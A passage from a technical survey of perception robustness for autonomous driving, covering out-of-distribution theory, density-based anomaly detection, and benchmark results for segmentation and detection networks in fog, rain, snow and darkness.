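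The bound is more useful as a guide to what generated training data must achieve. Suppose the source is now generated foggy images and the target is real ones. The divergence is small only if no two networks disagree much more often on one kind of image than on the other. λ is small only if a single network can be accurate on both, which is impossible if the generator often erases a car but keeps its label. Adding some labelled real images helps. If training gives the real images weight w and the generated ones weight 1 − w, Ben-David and colleagues show that the weighted error differs from the error in real fog by at most (1 − w)(½d + λ). A larger w lowers this limit, but when the real sample is small it also makes the result depend more on chance.

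### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

A network's softmax scores can rise on unfamiliar inputs, which can make its errors more dangerous. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from linear layers, such as convolutions, and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

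Take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing factor s, so that the input moves outwards along a straight ray. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and later re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on the score of each class k is

s · a_k + b_k

with fixed numbers a_k and b_k. The class with the largest a_k pulls ahead of the others by a margin that grows in proportion to s, and softmax turns this growing margin into a confidence that approaches 1.

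Suppose that in the last region the score for "car" is 0.2s and the score for "road" is 0.1s + 2. At s = 20 the scores are equal and each class gets a probability of 50%. At s = 50 "car" leads by 3 and gets 95%. At s = 100 it leads by 8 and gets 99.97%, although the input is now further from anything in the training data. A common way to reduce overconfidence is to divide all scores by a constant, known as the temperature. This only delays the rise towards 100%, because the lead still grows without limit as s increases.

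The theorem holds for almost every x, provided that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in any region. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition. A more serious limitation is that the theorem requires s to grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum. They therefore scaled up images of random noise until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. For each of the four classifiers they tested, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still produced a confidence above 95%.

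Fog pulls pixel values towards a common grey instead of pushing the image outwards along such a ray, so the theorem does not predict high confidence in fog. The theorem also has little bearing on a sofa on the road, whose pixel values are ordinary. The evidence for inputs of this kind is experimental. The CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs for which every answer it could give was wrong.

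This behaviour comes from the architecture. In a radial basis function network, each class score is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, the bumps shrink towards zero, the scores become nearly equal, and softmax gives each of K classes a confidence of about 1/K. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a class to ReLU networks that dominates the original classes far from the training data. This provably prevents confidence in the original classes from becoming arbitrarily high there.

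Hein and colleagues tried a different remedy, training classifiers to give low confidence on noise images, including the slightly altered versions that drew the highest confidence they could find. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but its confidence on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes, stayed at 76%. A remedy for inputs far from the training data may therefore do nothing for inputs close to it. Many unfamiliar road scenes are probably close, since they show an ordinary street with one strange object.

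### High density does not mean familiar

A separate generative model might detect images unlike the training data better than the classifier's own confidence does, by flagging those to which it assigns low density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with Glow, a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10. The paper measured density in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

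| Images scored by the CIFAR-10 model | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 3.46 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.39 |
| Images of one uniform colour | 0.59 |

The model gave higher density to images of house numbers, which it was not trained on, than to photographs like those in its training data. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. An alarm for low density would therefore flag the familiar photographs before the house numbers.

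The same ordering appeared with a VAE and with PixelCNN, a model that generates an image pixel by pixel. Averaging five Glow models did not change it. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because the house numbers had the higher density throughout. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers instead, the CIFAR-10 images did not receive a higher density.

A Gaussian distribution shows how a point can have a very high density and yet almost never occur. Give each of 3,072 dimensions an independent standard bell curve. The log-density is

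log p(x) = −1,536 · log(2π) − ½‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates. The density is highest at the all-zero point. In a random sample each squared coordinate averages 1, so ‖x‖² averages 3,072 and the log-density averages 1,536 nats below the peak. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, or a factor of about 2.7 in density.) The all-zero point is therefore about 10^667 times as dense as a sample with average log-density.

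Samples almost never fall near zero because there is so little space there. Nearly all of them lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √3,072, or 55.4, from zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A ball of half that radius has only 2^−3,072 of the volume of the full ball, or about 10^−925. The density is higher inside the smaller ball, but not nearly enough to compensate, and the probability that a sample lands there is below 10^−424. Information theorists call a region like this shell, where the log-density is close to its average and nearly all the probability lies, the **typical set**.

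Uniform grey images resemble the all-zero point, and house numbers lie part of the way towards it. The house-number images have average pixel values similar to those of CIFAR-10, but their variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. In the Gaussian example, lowering the variance of the inputs from 1 to 0.8 raises their average log-density by 307 nats. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar effect for a simplified version of Glow, using an approximation that assumes equal means, and confirmed it by showing that reducing the contrast of images raised their density.

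Fog also reduces contrast. At a distance where half the light gets through, the variance in brightness between surfaces falls to a quarter. A density model trained on clear streets might therefore rate a foggy street as more probable than a clear one. This is an extrapolation, because Nalisnick and colleagues did not test street images. Fog also changes the average brightness, which could lower the density again.

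### Densities depend on the coordinates

Better models may not remove these failures. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a model that reproduced the true density exactly would not guarantee that anomalies are detected. Changing how the data are represented can change their density without changing which objects are anomalies.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a camera records brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and 90% of pixels fall evenly in the dark half and 10% in the bright half. The density is 1.8 in the dark half and 0.2 in the bright half, so bright pixels look unusual. Now re-code the brightness without losing any information. Stretch the dark half to cover the range from 0 to 0.95 and squeeze the bright half into the rest. Each density falls or rises according to the stretching:

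| Pixels | Share | Density on the original scale | Density on the new scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 90% | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| Bright | 10% | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The bright pixels are as rare as before, but they now have the higher density. Real cameras also apply brightness curves, which engineers choose for reasons unrelated to detecting anomalies.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible change of coordinates can make the density at every input equal any chosen score, provided the score is continuous and never falls below some positive number. The change needs to alter only one coordinate. A detector that treats low density as a sign of an anomaly can therefore be made to rank inputs in almost any order.

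Fixing the overall shape of the distribution doesn't solve the problem, even if a developer requires coordinates in which the data form a standard Gaussian, as many generative models do. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a reversible map that leaves the whole distribution unchanged but exchanges the densities of any two chosen points, such as a normal image and an anomaly. The map first makes the density uniform in a small neighbourhood containing both points, then rotates that neighbourhood.

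The proofs show that density can fail, but not that it fails on ordinary camera images, and one objection is that nobody uses such contrived coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh reply that pixel values are themselves an arbitrary choice, and they construct a failure in ordinary pixel colours. In an image made mostly of near-black pixels, a person would pick out the few white ones, but a perfect density model flags a shade of dark grey that is hard to tell from the black.

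The argument assumes that the true density is above zero everywhere, which is disputed. If anomalies had a density of exactly zero, no smooth reversible change of coordinates could hide them, and a perfect model would catch them all. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath hold that anomalies do have zero density, and attribute the failures to errors in the fitted models. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding any Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. Camera images always contain some noise, though a density can be positive and still too small to matter in practice.

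### Typicality, ratios and learned features

Several methods are meant to fix the density score. One of them, the typicality test, flags an input whose log-density is unusually far from the average in either direction. In the Gaussian example, it catches the all-zero point, whose log-density is 39 standard deviations above average. But it accepts any input whose log-density is average. For example, it accepts the point whose first coordinate is 55.4 and whose other 3,071 coordinates are zero. That point's log-density is almost exactly average, although a standard bell curve essentially never produces a value of 55.4. The test's result also depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. Le Lan and Dinh point out that one can map the data to a uniform distribution, where every input has the same density and so passes the test.

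Likelihood ratios do not depend on the choice of coordinates. The score is p(x)/p_bg(x), where p_bg is the density of a background distribution meant to represent anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities at x by the same factor, which cancels. In the brightness example, if the background is uniform on the original scale, the ratios are 1.8 for dark pixels and 0.2 for bright ones. On the new scale, the background densities are 0.53 and 10, and the ratios are unchanged.

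The background distribution is hard to choose because it amounts to a guess about how anomalies look, and a detector built on the wrong guess can miss the real ones. Le Lan and Dinh list several candidates, including the training distribution with noise added and a broader distribution that contains the training data. They still consider density ratios more promising than plain density, because a developer has to state the guess openly.

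Likelihood regret is a related score for VAEs. For each new image, the method adjusts the encoder to fit that image alone and measures how much the model's bound on the log-density improves. A large improvement suggests that the original encoder fit the image poorly, which is evidence, but not proof, that the image is unfamiliar. Both values of the bound are for the same image, so the effect of a change of coordinates cancels here as well. The method needs no explicit background distribution, but it needs extra optimisation for every image, and a moving car has little computing time to spare.

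Another option is to model the density of a perception network's internal features instead of pixels. Such features may ignore contrast and respond to shapes and objects, which would remove the advantage of grey images. Le Lan and Dinh object that the coordinate problem persists even if the features contain only relevant information, since one can stretch and squeeze feature space too. Features can also lose information. If a network maps a sofa and an empty road to the same features, no density model built on them can separate the two. Whether feature densities work is therefore an empirical question, which experiments with whole-scene monitors address.

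### When a detector can learn what is unfamiliar

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask whether any detector, density-based or not, can succeed when trained only on familiar data. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable error as its training set grows, at the same rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

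If the combinations include every possible distribution, detection is not learnable, because the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can overlap, meaning some inputs can come from either. Suppose featureless grey images, in which fog hides everything ahead, make up 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of all inputs are unfamiliar, then 1,000 inputs include 95 familiar grey images and 25 unfamiliar ones, and a detector makes fewer mistakes by accepting grey images. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, the counts are 50 and 250, and it should reject them. The detector cannot learn from familiar training images how common unfamiliar inputs are or how often they look grey, so it has no basis for the choice.

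Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is learnable for standard fully connected ReLU networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition only in a formal sense, because a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels with 256 levels per value can take about 10^7,398 forms. The guarantee also requires a sufficiently large network.

Detection can be learned if the system can learn to classify the familiar inputs, the input space is bounded and closed, and a gap of some minimum size separates all familiar inputs from all unfamiliar ones. A simple method that measures the distance to the nearest training examples then works. Fang and colleagues associate this case with images that differ clearly in both content and style, such as handwritten digits and photographs. When familiar and unfamiliar images are similar, they may overlap, and whether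 detection is feasible remains an open question.

In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues reach similar conclusions for AUROC, so changing the metric does not remove the obstacle. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition. They also study algorithms that eventually succeed on every distribution but may need more data for some than for others, with no limit fixed in advance. This makes several cases learnable that are not learnable under the stricter definition:

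| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Learnable with no limit on data? | Learnable with a limit fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size between them | Yes | If the familiar inputs span a region of limited, known size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly | Yes | If the familiar inputs span a region of limited, known size |
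| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| As in the previous row, and the familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No |

"No" means that the assumption does not guarantee success in general, though a particular distribution may still be easy. Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that simple classes of detectors are learnable whenever a perfect detector exists. In their counterexample, each candidate detector rejects a single number between 0 and 1 and accepts the rest. A training set shows that certain numbers are familiar, but however large it is, infinitely many others could still be the one to reject.

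If a share q of inputs is unfamiliar, and the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below q(1 − q) for all such distributions. When q is 10%, this limit is 9%. A detector that never raises an alarm has an error of 10%, so the best possible guarantee is hardly better than having no detector.

If a gap of known size τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, a detector can accept every input less than τ from a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and as the training set grows it will accept nearly all the familiar ones. This may take an enormous number of examples. A 3,072-dimensional cube, for instance, divides into 2^3,072 boxes half as wide. Real images occupy only a tiny part of the cube, but nobody knows how many examples would cover that part.

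Pixel values always have a minimum and a maximum, so for camera images the doubtful assumption is the gap. In an image with two million pixels, a distant sofa might cover 2,000 of them and change each colour value there by 100 levels. This moves the image about 7,700 levels in pixel space. A passing cloud that darkens every value by 10 levels moves it about 24,500, more than three times as far. A ball wide enough to include the image with the cloud would also include the one with the sofa. A detector based on distance therefore needs to use a representation in which a sofa moves the image farther than a cloud does, or to examine each part of the image separately.

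### What only experiments can settle

No theorem establishes that such a representation exists for road scenes, so researchers have to show a particular network unfamiliar objects and check whether their features lie apart from those of familiar ones. They also have to measure accuracy in fog on labelled foggy images, because the adaptation bound is too loose to predict it. Finally, they have to test whether generated fog is close enough to real fog to be worth training on.

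The learnability results also limit how far one can trust a successful test. A detector that finds every object in a benchmark has been shown to work only for those objects on those roads. Since no method works for all possible anomalies, extending the result to other objects means assuming that they resemble those in the test. Success on a benchmark of sofas, boxes and animals may be little evidence that a detector will find smoke or a fallen power line. The theory is even less informative about behaviour shift, which happens over many frames, because it treats inputs as independent images with fixed labels.

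## Tests of perception in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Researchers measure how much accuracy a network loses in fog by testing it on labelled images, which they obtain in one of two ways. Some add artificial weather to clear photographs, which changes how objects look but not where they are. Others photograph real fog, rain, snow and darkness. These photographs get the optics right, but they show different streets and traffic from the clear images, and often come from a different camera. An ideal test would record the same scene in clear and bad weather, with everything in the same position. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) calls this nearly impossible, because vehicles and pedestrians move before the weather changes.

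### Artificial weather at graded strengths

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) tested detectors trained only on undamaged images. It applied 15 artificial corruptions, including fog, snow, blur and sensor noise, to every test image in three collections, each at five strengths. On Cityscapes, a standard detector called Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 36.4% on clear images and 12.2% on average over all corruptions and strengths, so it kept a third of its accuracy. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of simpler everyday photographs, it kept 60% of its accuracy on clear images. Later benchmarks apply the same design to other sensor setups, for example RoboBEV to 3D detection from several cameras and Robo3D to lidar.

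Michaelis and colleagues also tested the detector on Foggy Cityscapes, which contains the same street scenes with more realistic artificial fog:

| Fog density β (per metre) | Visibility | Average precision | Share of clear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | – | 36.4% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 30.2% | 83% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 25.1% | 69% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 18.7% | 51% |

Even in the densest of these fogs, 37% of the light from an object 50 metres away reaches the camera. At that distance, the pedestrian in the dark coat from the earlier example would still be 37 grey levels darker than the wall, and 14 levels darker at 100 metres. Much of the loss therefore probably involves objects that are still visible in the image.

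How much a corruption changes an image's pixels is a poor guide to how much it reduces accuracy. Fog and brightness changes alter every pixel but preserve local structure, while impulse noise alters only a few pixels and is far more damaging. Across the corruptions, Michaelis and colleagues found that larger pixel changes tended to go with slightly better accuracy (a correlation of 0.45).

Artificial weather leaves out much of what real weather does to a street. A snow filter adds flakes to the air but does not bury the kerb. Michaelis and colleagues therefore repeated the test on real images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. A detector trained on clear-weather images had an average precision of 27.8% on clear images, 27.6% on rainy ones and 23.6% on snowy ones. A detector trained on daytime images fell from 30.0% to 21.5% at night. Results on real images depend on how severe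 the weather was, and many of the images labelled "rainy" showed only a wet road, which may explain why rain had so little effect.

### Real weather in ACDC

Sakaridis and colleagues recorded the ACDC dataset in Switzerland and kept only the stretches with intense fog, rain, snow or darkness. They used GPS to match each frame to one of the same place in clear conditions. They divided the images by location so that no place appears in both the training and the test data. The 4,006 images are split into 1,600 for training, 406 for validation and 2,000 for testing, and the test labels are not public.

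HRNet, a leading segmentation network of the time, has an mIoU of 80.4% on Cityscapes. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained it on Cityscapes and tested it on ACDC, it scored 35.3% overall and 20.6% at night. Weather is not the only difference between the two datasets, however, because the camera and the country change as well. One of their experiments shows how much this might matter. They trained a network called DeepLabv3+ on one condition at a time and tested it on all four:

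| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (clear) | 45.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% |
| ACDC fog | 68.7% | 40.7% | 63.5% | 59.1% |
| ACDC night | 58.5% | 59.2% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| ACDC rain | 65.2% | 46.0% | 73.5% | 63.5% |
| ACDC snow | 59.2% | 38.0% | 69.3% | 70.5% |

The network trained on fog was not trained on any snow images from ACDC, but in snow it still scored 17 points more than the network trained on Cityscapes. That is 60% of the gain from training on snow itself. The experiment does not establish whether this is because fog and snow have a lot in common or because much of the original loss came from the unfamiliar camera and streets. Even the matched pairs are not perfectly controlled, since the camera was in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow.

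### Five detectors in unfamiliar weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, published a similar test of object detectors. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them, without any adaptation, on ACDC. Three belong to the fast YOLO family, which draws all its boxes in a single pass. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR is based on a transformer. The score is mAP50, for which a box must overlap the real object by at least 50%, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people. The weather columns show the percentage of the clear-weather score that each detector lost:

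| Detector | Clear score | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60% | 0 | 29 | 24 | 58 |
| YOLOv8m | 67% | 0 | 25 | 23 | 53 |
| YOLO11m | 68% | 0 | 24 | 24 | 54 |
| Faster R-CNN | 56% | 0 | 19 | 16 | 50 |
| DETR | 28% | 3 | 35 | 24 | 63 |

Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, an average of 80% over the four conditions. YOLO11m kept 75% but was still more accurate, with an average score of 51% against Faster R-CNN's 45%. DETR lost the most, but its clear-weather score was so low that the result is weak evidence about transformers in general.

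The zeros for fog may reflect easier scenes rather than harmless fog. The clear images came from BDD100K and the foggy ones, shot in Switzerland, from ACDC, so the country and camera changed along with the weather. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog than in clear weather, and Mahin and colleagues count every such gain as a drop of zero. On Foggy Cityscapes, where only the fog changes, Faster R-CNN lost half its accuracy. The rain results are also uncertain, because the rain set contains 1,661 images, whereas Sakaridis and colleagues annotated 1,000 rainy scenes.

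The night figures depend heavily on a few vehicles. Trucks lost 73% to 91% of their score at night and buses 77% to 88%, but the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses, compared with 2,000 cars and 829 people. YOLO11m found five of the 22 trucks. Since each class has equal weight, these 79 vehicles determine half of the night score. For cars and people alone, YOLO11m's score drops 27% instead of 54%.

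YOLO11m found 55% of the people in the clear test images but only 36% at night. The other detectors found between 25% and 39% at night.

Mahin and colleagues also measured calibration, or how closely a detector's confidence matches how often its boxes are correct. For the three YOLO detectors, the average gap stayed below 3 percentage points in all conditions and was smaller at night than by day. For DETR, it rose from 44 points in clear weather to 58 at night. But the measure covers only the boxes a detector draws, not the people it misses, so a well-calibrated detector can still miss two thirds of the people in front of the car.

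### Texture, training data and lost signal

One possible cause of these failures is that networks rely more on surface texture, which fog and noise disturb, than on shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues found that image classifiers tended to label a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Training on stylised images, in which a random painting supplies the texture, made classifiers rely more on shape and cope better with corruptions.

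Michaelis and colleagues tried this on object detectors by adding a stylised copy of every training image. In the densest artificial fog, the average precision of Faster R-CNN rose from 18.7% to 26.2%, recovering 42% of the loss caused by the fog, and its score in clear weather hardly changed. On real images, the stylised copies recovered only 0.6 of the 4.2 points lost in snow and 1.0 of the 8.5 points lost at night. Reliance on texture may therefore explain a good part of the loss in artificial fog but little of the loss at night. Stylised copies also make the training data more varied in general, so even the gain in fog may not come only from reduced reliance on texture.

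Another possible cause is that training sets contain few examples of bad weather. Sakaridis and colleagues inspected the 10,000 images in BDD100K's segmentation set and found 345 taken at night and 23 in fog. More examples help. An older network, DeepLabv2, scored 38.0% on ACDC after training on Cityscapes, 47.1% after training on 100 labelled ACDC images and 55.3% with all 1,600, so the first hundred images brought more than half of the gain. HRNet rose from 35.3% to 75.0% with the full set. Trained on both ACDC and Cityscapes, it scored 74.8% on ACDC and 81.2% on Cityscapes, so training on bad weather did not make it worse in good weather. Since HRNet recovered 40 of the 45 points it had lost, the images must have contained most of the information it needed. Some of the recovery comes from adapting to the camera and the streets.

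Part of the loss may also come from information that the camera never recorded. Sakaridis and colleagues estimated the effect of such gaps with a score that lets a network declare pixels uncertain. An unreadable pixel counts as correct if the network declares it uncertain, while a readable pixel then counts as wrong. They gave a network called RefineNet a perfect map of the regions that annotators could not read:

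| Condition | Score without the map | Score with the map |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 63.6% | 67.9% |
| Night | 52.2% | 61.1% |
| Rain | 66.4% | 67.9% |
| Snow | 62.5% | 64.0% |

The map halves the gap between night and rain, from 14 points to 7. This suggests that lost signal accounts for much of the difficulty at night but little of it in rain and snow. A car has no such map. When Sakaridis and colleagues instead used the network's own softmax scores as the measure of certainty, the result at night was 51.4%, slightly worse than treating every pixel as certain.

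Leta and colleagues found that fog, rain and snow change the red, green and blue channels of an image in nearly the same way, with a correlation above 0.8 between the changes. At night the correlation is about 0.5, because street lamps and headlights light the scene unevenly and the sensor adds noise. A correction that works for fog may therefore fail at night.

### What large-scale pretraining changed

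A perception network usually has a backbone, which turns the image into features, and a smaller head, which turns the features into labels or boxes. Michaelis and colleagues reported in 2019 that the backbone matters more than the head for robustness. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, a stronger backbone raised Faster R-CNN's score by 5.0 points on clean images and 5.2 on corrupted ones. A more elaborate head added 4.1 points on clean images but only 1.9 on corrupted ones.

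Vision foundation models improve backbones much further. DINOv2, for example, learns general features from a very large collection of unlabeled images. *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior* (2023) introduces Rein, which leaves DINOv2's 304 million parameters unchanged and trains about 3 million new ones between its layers. *SoMA* (2024) splits each of DINOv2's weight matrices into components and adjusts only the weakest, to preserve most of what the model learned in pretraining.

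The main alternative is unsupervised domain adaptation, which trains the network on labelled Cityscapes images and on the 1,600 ACDC training images without their labels. A slowly changing copy of the network, called the teacher, predicts the missing labels, and the network learns from those predictions. Results for this approach on the ACDC test set rose from 55.4% for DAFormer to 73.8% for WA2Net, according to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *ICM*. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports 72.9%.

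| Network | Backbone from a foundation model | Images used to train for the task | ACDC test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | No | Cityscapes | 35.3% |
| DAFormer | No | Cityscapes, unlabelled ACDC | 55.4% |
| WA2Net | No | Cityscapes, unlabelled ACDC | 73.8% |
| HRNet | No | Labelled ACDC | 75.0% |
| ICM | DINOv3 | Cityscapes, unlabelled ACDC | 75.7% |
| Rein | DINOv2 | Cityscapes | 77.6% |
| VLTSeg | EVA-02 | Cityscapes | 77.9% |
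| SoMA | DINOv2 | Cityscapes | 78.8% |

A network built on DINOv2 that learned its task only from clear daytime images does better in bad weather than HRNet did after training on labelled bad-weather images. One such network, SoMA, scores 73.2% at night, while HRNet trained on the same Cityscapes images scored 20.6%. Neither of two methods published in autumn 2026 exceeds SoMA's overall score. Li and colleagues reach 75.7% with a smaller backbone, and Leta and colleagues reach 75.1% with a compact network trained on labelled ACDC images.

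The method used to adapt DINOv2 makes little difference. Ordinary retraining of all its parameters gives 77.7%, only 1.1 points less than SoMA. The size of the image sections used in training matters more. Reducing them from 1,024 × 1,024 to 512 × 512 pixels lowers SoMA's score to 74.4% and its night score by more than 11 points. People comparing methods can easily mistake the effect of such a setting for progress. They can also confuse protocols. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) lists SoMA among the methods that use unlabelled ACDC images, but *SoMA* gives Cityscapes as the only source of training data for this result.

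Shapiro and colleagues also compared the conditions with better controls. They trained a Rein network on Cityscapes and then on ACDC's clear images, so the camera and the country were no longer new to it. On the validation images it scored 78.6% in clear weather, 83.5% in fog, 78.7% in rain, 77.0% in snow and 57.8% at night. The fog score was probably highest because the foggy scenes were easier. Night was the only condition with a large drop, 20.8 points below clear weather. Adding real bad-weather images to the training data raised the snow score by 5.6 points but the night score by only 4.3, which is further evidence that part of the night problem comes from the camera signal.

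Object detection has also improved. *SoMA* tests detectors trained only on sunny daytime scenes. On rainy nights, the best detector with an older backbone scored 24.5% mAP, compared with 47.6% for a detector with a DINOv2 backbone. The DINOv2 detector also had a better head, so the backbone does not explain the whole difference.

These results do not show that networks can handle conditions they have never seen. The images used to pretrain foundation models almost certainly include some snow, fog and darkness, though Li and colleagues note that such scenes are rare in them. A snowy street is therefore not strictly out-of-distribution for a DINOv2 network, even if its labelled training images were all sunny. The size of foundation models is another drawback. DINOv2 alone has almost eight times as many parameters as the network by Leta and colleagues, which has 40 million and processes 93 half-resolution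 images per second on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles.

Generated night or fog images that improve HRNet may add nothing beyond what DINOv2 already provides. They are worth the effort only if they improve a network that starts from a foundation model such as DINOv2.

### What the scores leave out

Adverse conditions often occur together, but Sakaridis and colleagues recorded fog, rain, snow and darkness separately, so ACDC contains no snow or rain at night. The detection test in *SoMA* suggests that combinations are much harder. An older detector's mAP fell from 56.1% on sunny days to 36.6% on clear nights and 16.6% on rainy nights. The DINOv2 detector's mAP fell from 69.4% to 59.3% and 47.6%.

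All ACDC images also come from one camera model, a GoPro that stores 8-bit images. An automotive camera with a wider dynamic range might record more of a night scene, and a car with radar or lidar doesn't depend on the camera alone. The scores may therefore underestimate how well some cars perceive their surroundings. They also depend on which scenes are chosen. The networks that Leta and colleagues trained on all four conditions scored 55% to 56% on the night validation images, while the network they submitted for the test set scored 64.6% on its night images.

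A higher average can hide a loss in an important class. Li and colleagues' method beats WA2Net by 1.9 points of mIoU, the mean over 19 classes, and recognises people, riders and sidewalks better. But it scores 90.2% on road, against 94.5% for WA2Net, and 77.4% on sky, against 95.6%. Road accuracy may matter more for planning than the mean.

Missing a single pedestrian barely lowers a network's mean intersection over union (mIoU). Suppose an image shows one person close to the car, covering 30,000 pixels, and another far ahead, covering 300. A network that labels the near person perfectly but misses the distant one has an IoU of 30,000/30,300, or 99%, for the class "person". If it makes no other mistake, its mIoU over 19 classes is 99.95%. At motorway speed, the distant person may be the one the car has to start braking for.

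The scoring also treats each image separately, so it does not distinguish a pedestrian the network misses for one frame, a gap that tracking can bridge, from one it misses for three seconds. It also ignores objects outside the 19 classes, which ACDC's annotators gave a separate label, so a network that labels a sofa in the fog as "road" loses no points.

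## Tests on objects absent from the training data

Unlike ACDC's score, anomaly benchmarks measure how well a detector finds objects that belong to no labeled class. Their images show street scenes with animals, lost cargo or other unexpected objects, and the detector should give the pixels of these objects higher anomaly scores than the rest of the image. Most detectors start from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes and turn its output or internal features into an anomaly score, and only some use a generative model.

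### What counts as unknown

*From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025), a survey of these detectors, describes four common benchmarks, two of which have several parts:

| Benchmark | Validation / test images | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found (2016) | 1,036 / 1,068 | Small obstacles on the road |
| RoadAnomaly (2019) | 60 / none | Objects of all sizes, on or beside the road |
| Fishyscapes Static (2021) | 30 / 1,000 | Cut-outs pasted into Cityscapes images |
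| Fishyscapes Lost & Found (2021) | 100 / 275 | Small obstacles, with the roadside labelled too |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track (2021) | 10 / 100 | Objects anywhere in the scene |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track (2021) | 30 / 327 | Obstacles on the road |

The table leaves out a third part of Fishyscapes, called Web, which resembles Static but takes its cut-outs from the internet. The RoadAnomaly images also come from the internet. The anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan reuses the better RoadAnomaly images and adds 68 new ones.

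An object usually counts as unknown if it belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. A network may still have seen many such objects in training, because Cityscapes photographs also show things that have no evaluation class, such as rubbish bins. The definition also ignores position. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) points out that a traffic cone is harmless at the roadside but dangerous in the lane. Familiar objects in a strange state don't count as unknown either. A Waymo car hit a pickup that was being towed backwards, and under this definition the pickup would be an ordinary vehicle.

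Like mIoU, pixel-level anomaly metrics favour large objects, so a detector can miss a small box and still have an excellent FPR95. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also scores whole objects with F1, which is 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of objects found, FP the number of false detections and FN the number of objects missed. A detector that finds two of three objects and makes one false detection has an F1 of 4/6, or 67%. The benchmark averages F1 over several thresholds for how closely a detection must match the object. RbA, a leading detector from 2023, has an AP of 90.9% on the anomaly track but a mean F1 of 46.8%.

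### Regenerating the image from its labels

The oldest generative approach in common use is resynthesis, which Lis and colleagues introduced in 2019. A segmentation network first labels every pixel. A GAN trained on normal street scenes then draws a new image from these labels alone. If the segmentation network has labelled a cow as road, the GAN draws asphalt in its place. A third network compares this image with the original and gives a high anomaly score where their content differs.

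The label map contains no colours, so a red car may be regenerated as blue, and the whole street may be brighter. Subtracting one image from the other would therefore not work, and the comparison network has to learn to ignore such differences. It also has to handle mistakes in the label map, since a wrongly labelled bus is regenerated as something else and then looks like an anomaly.

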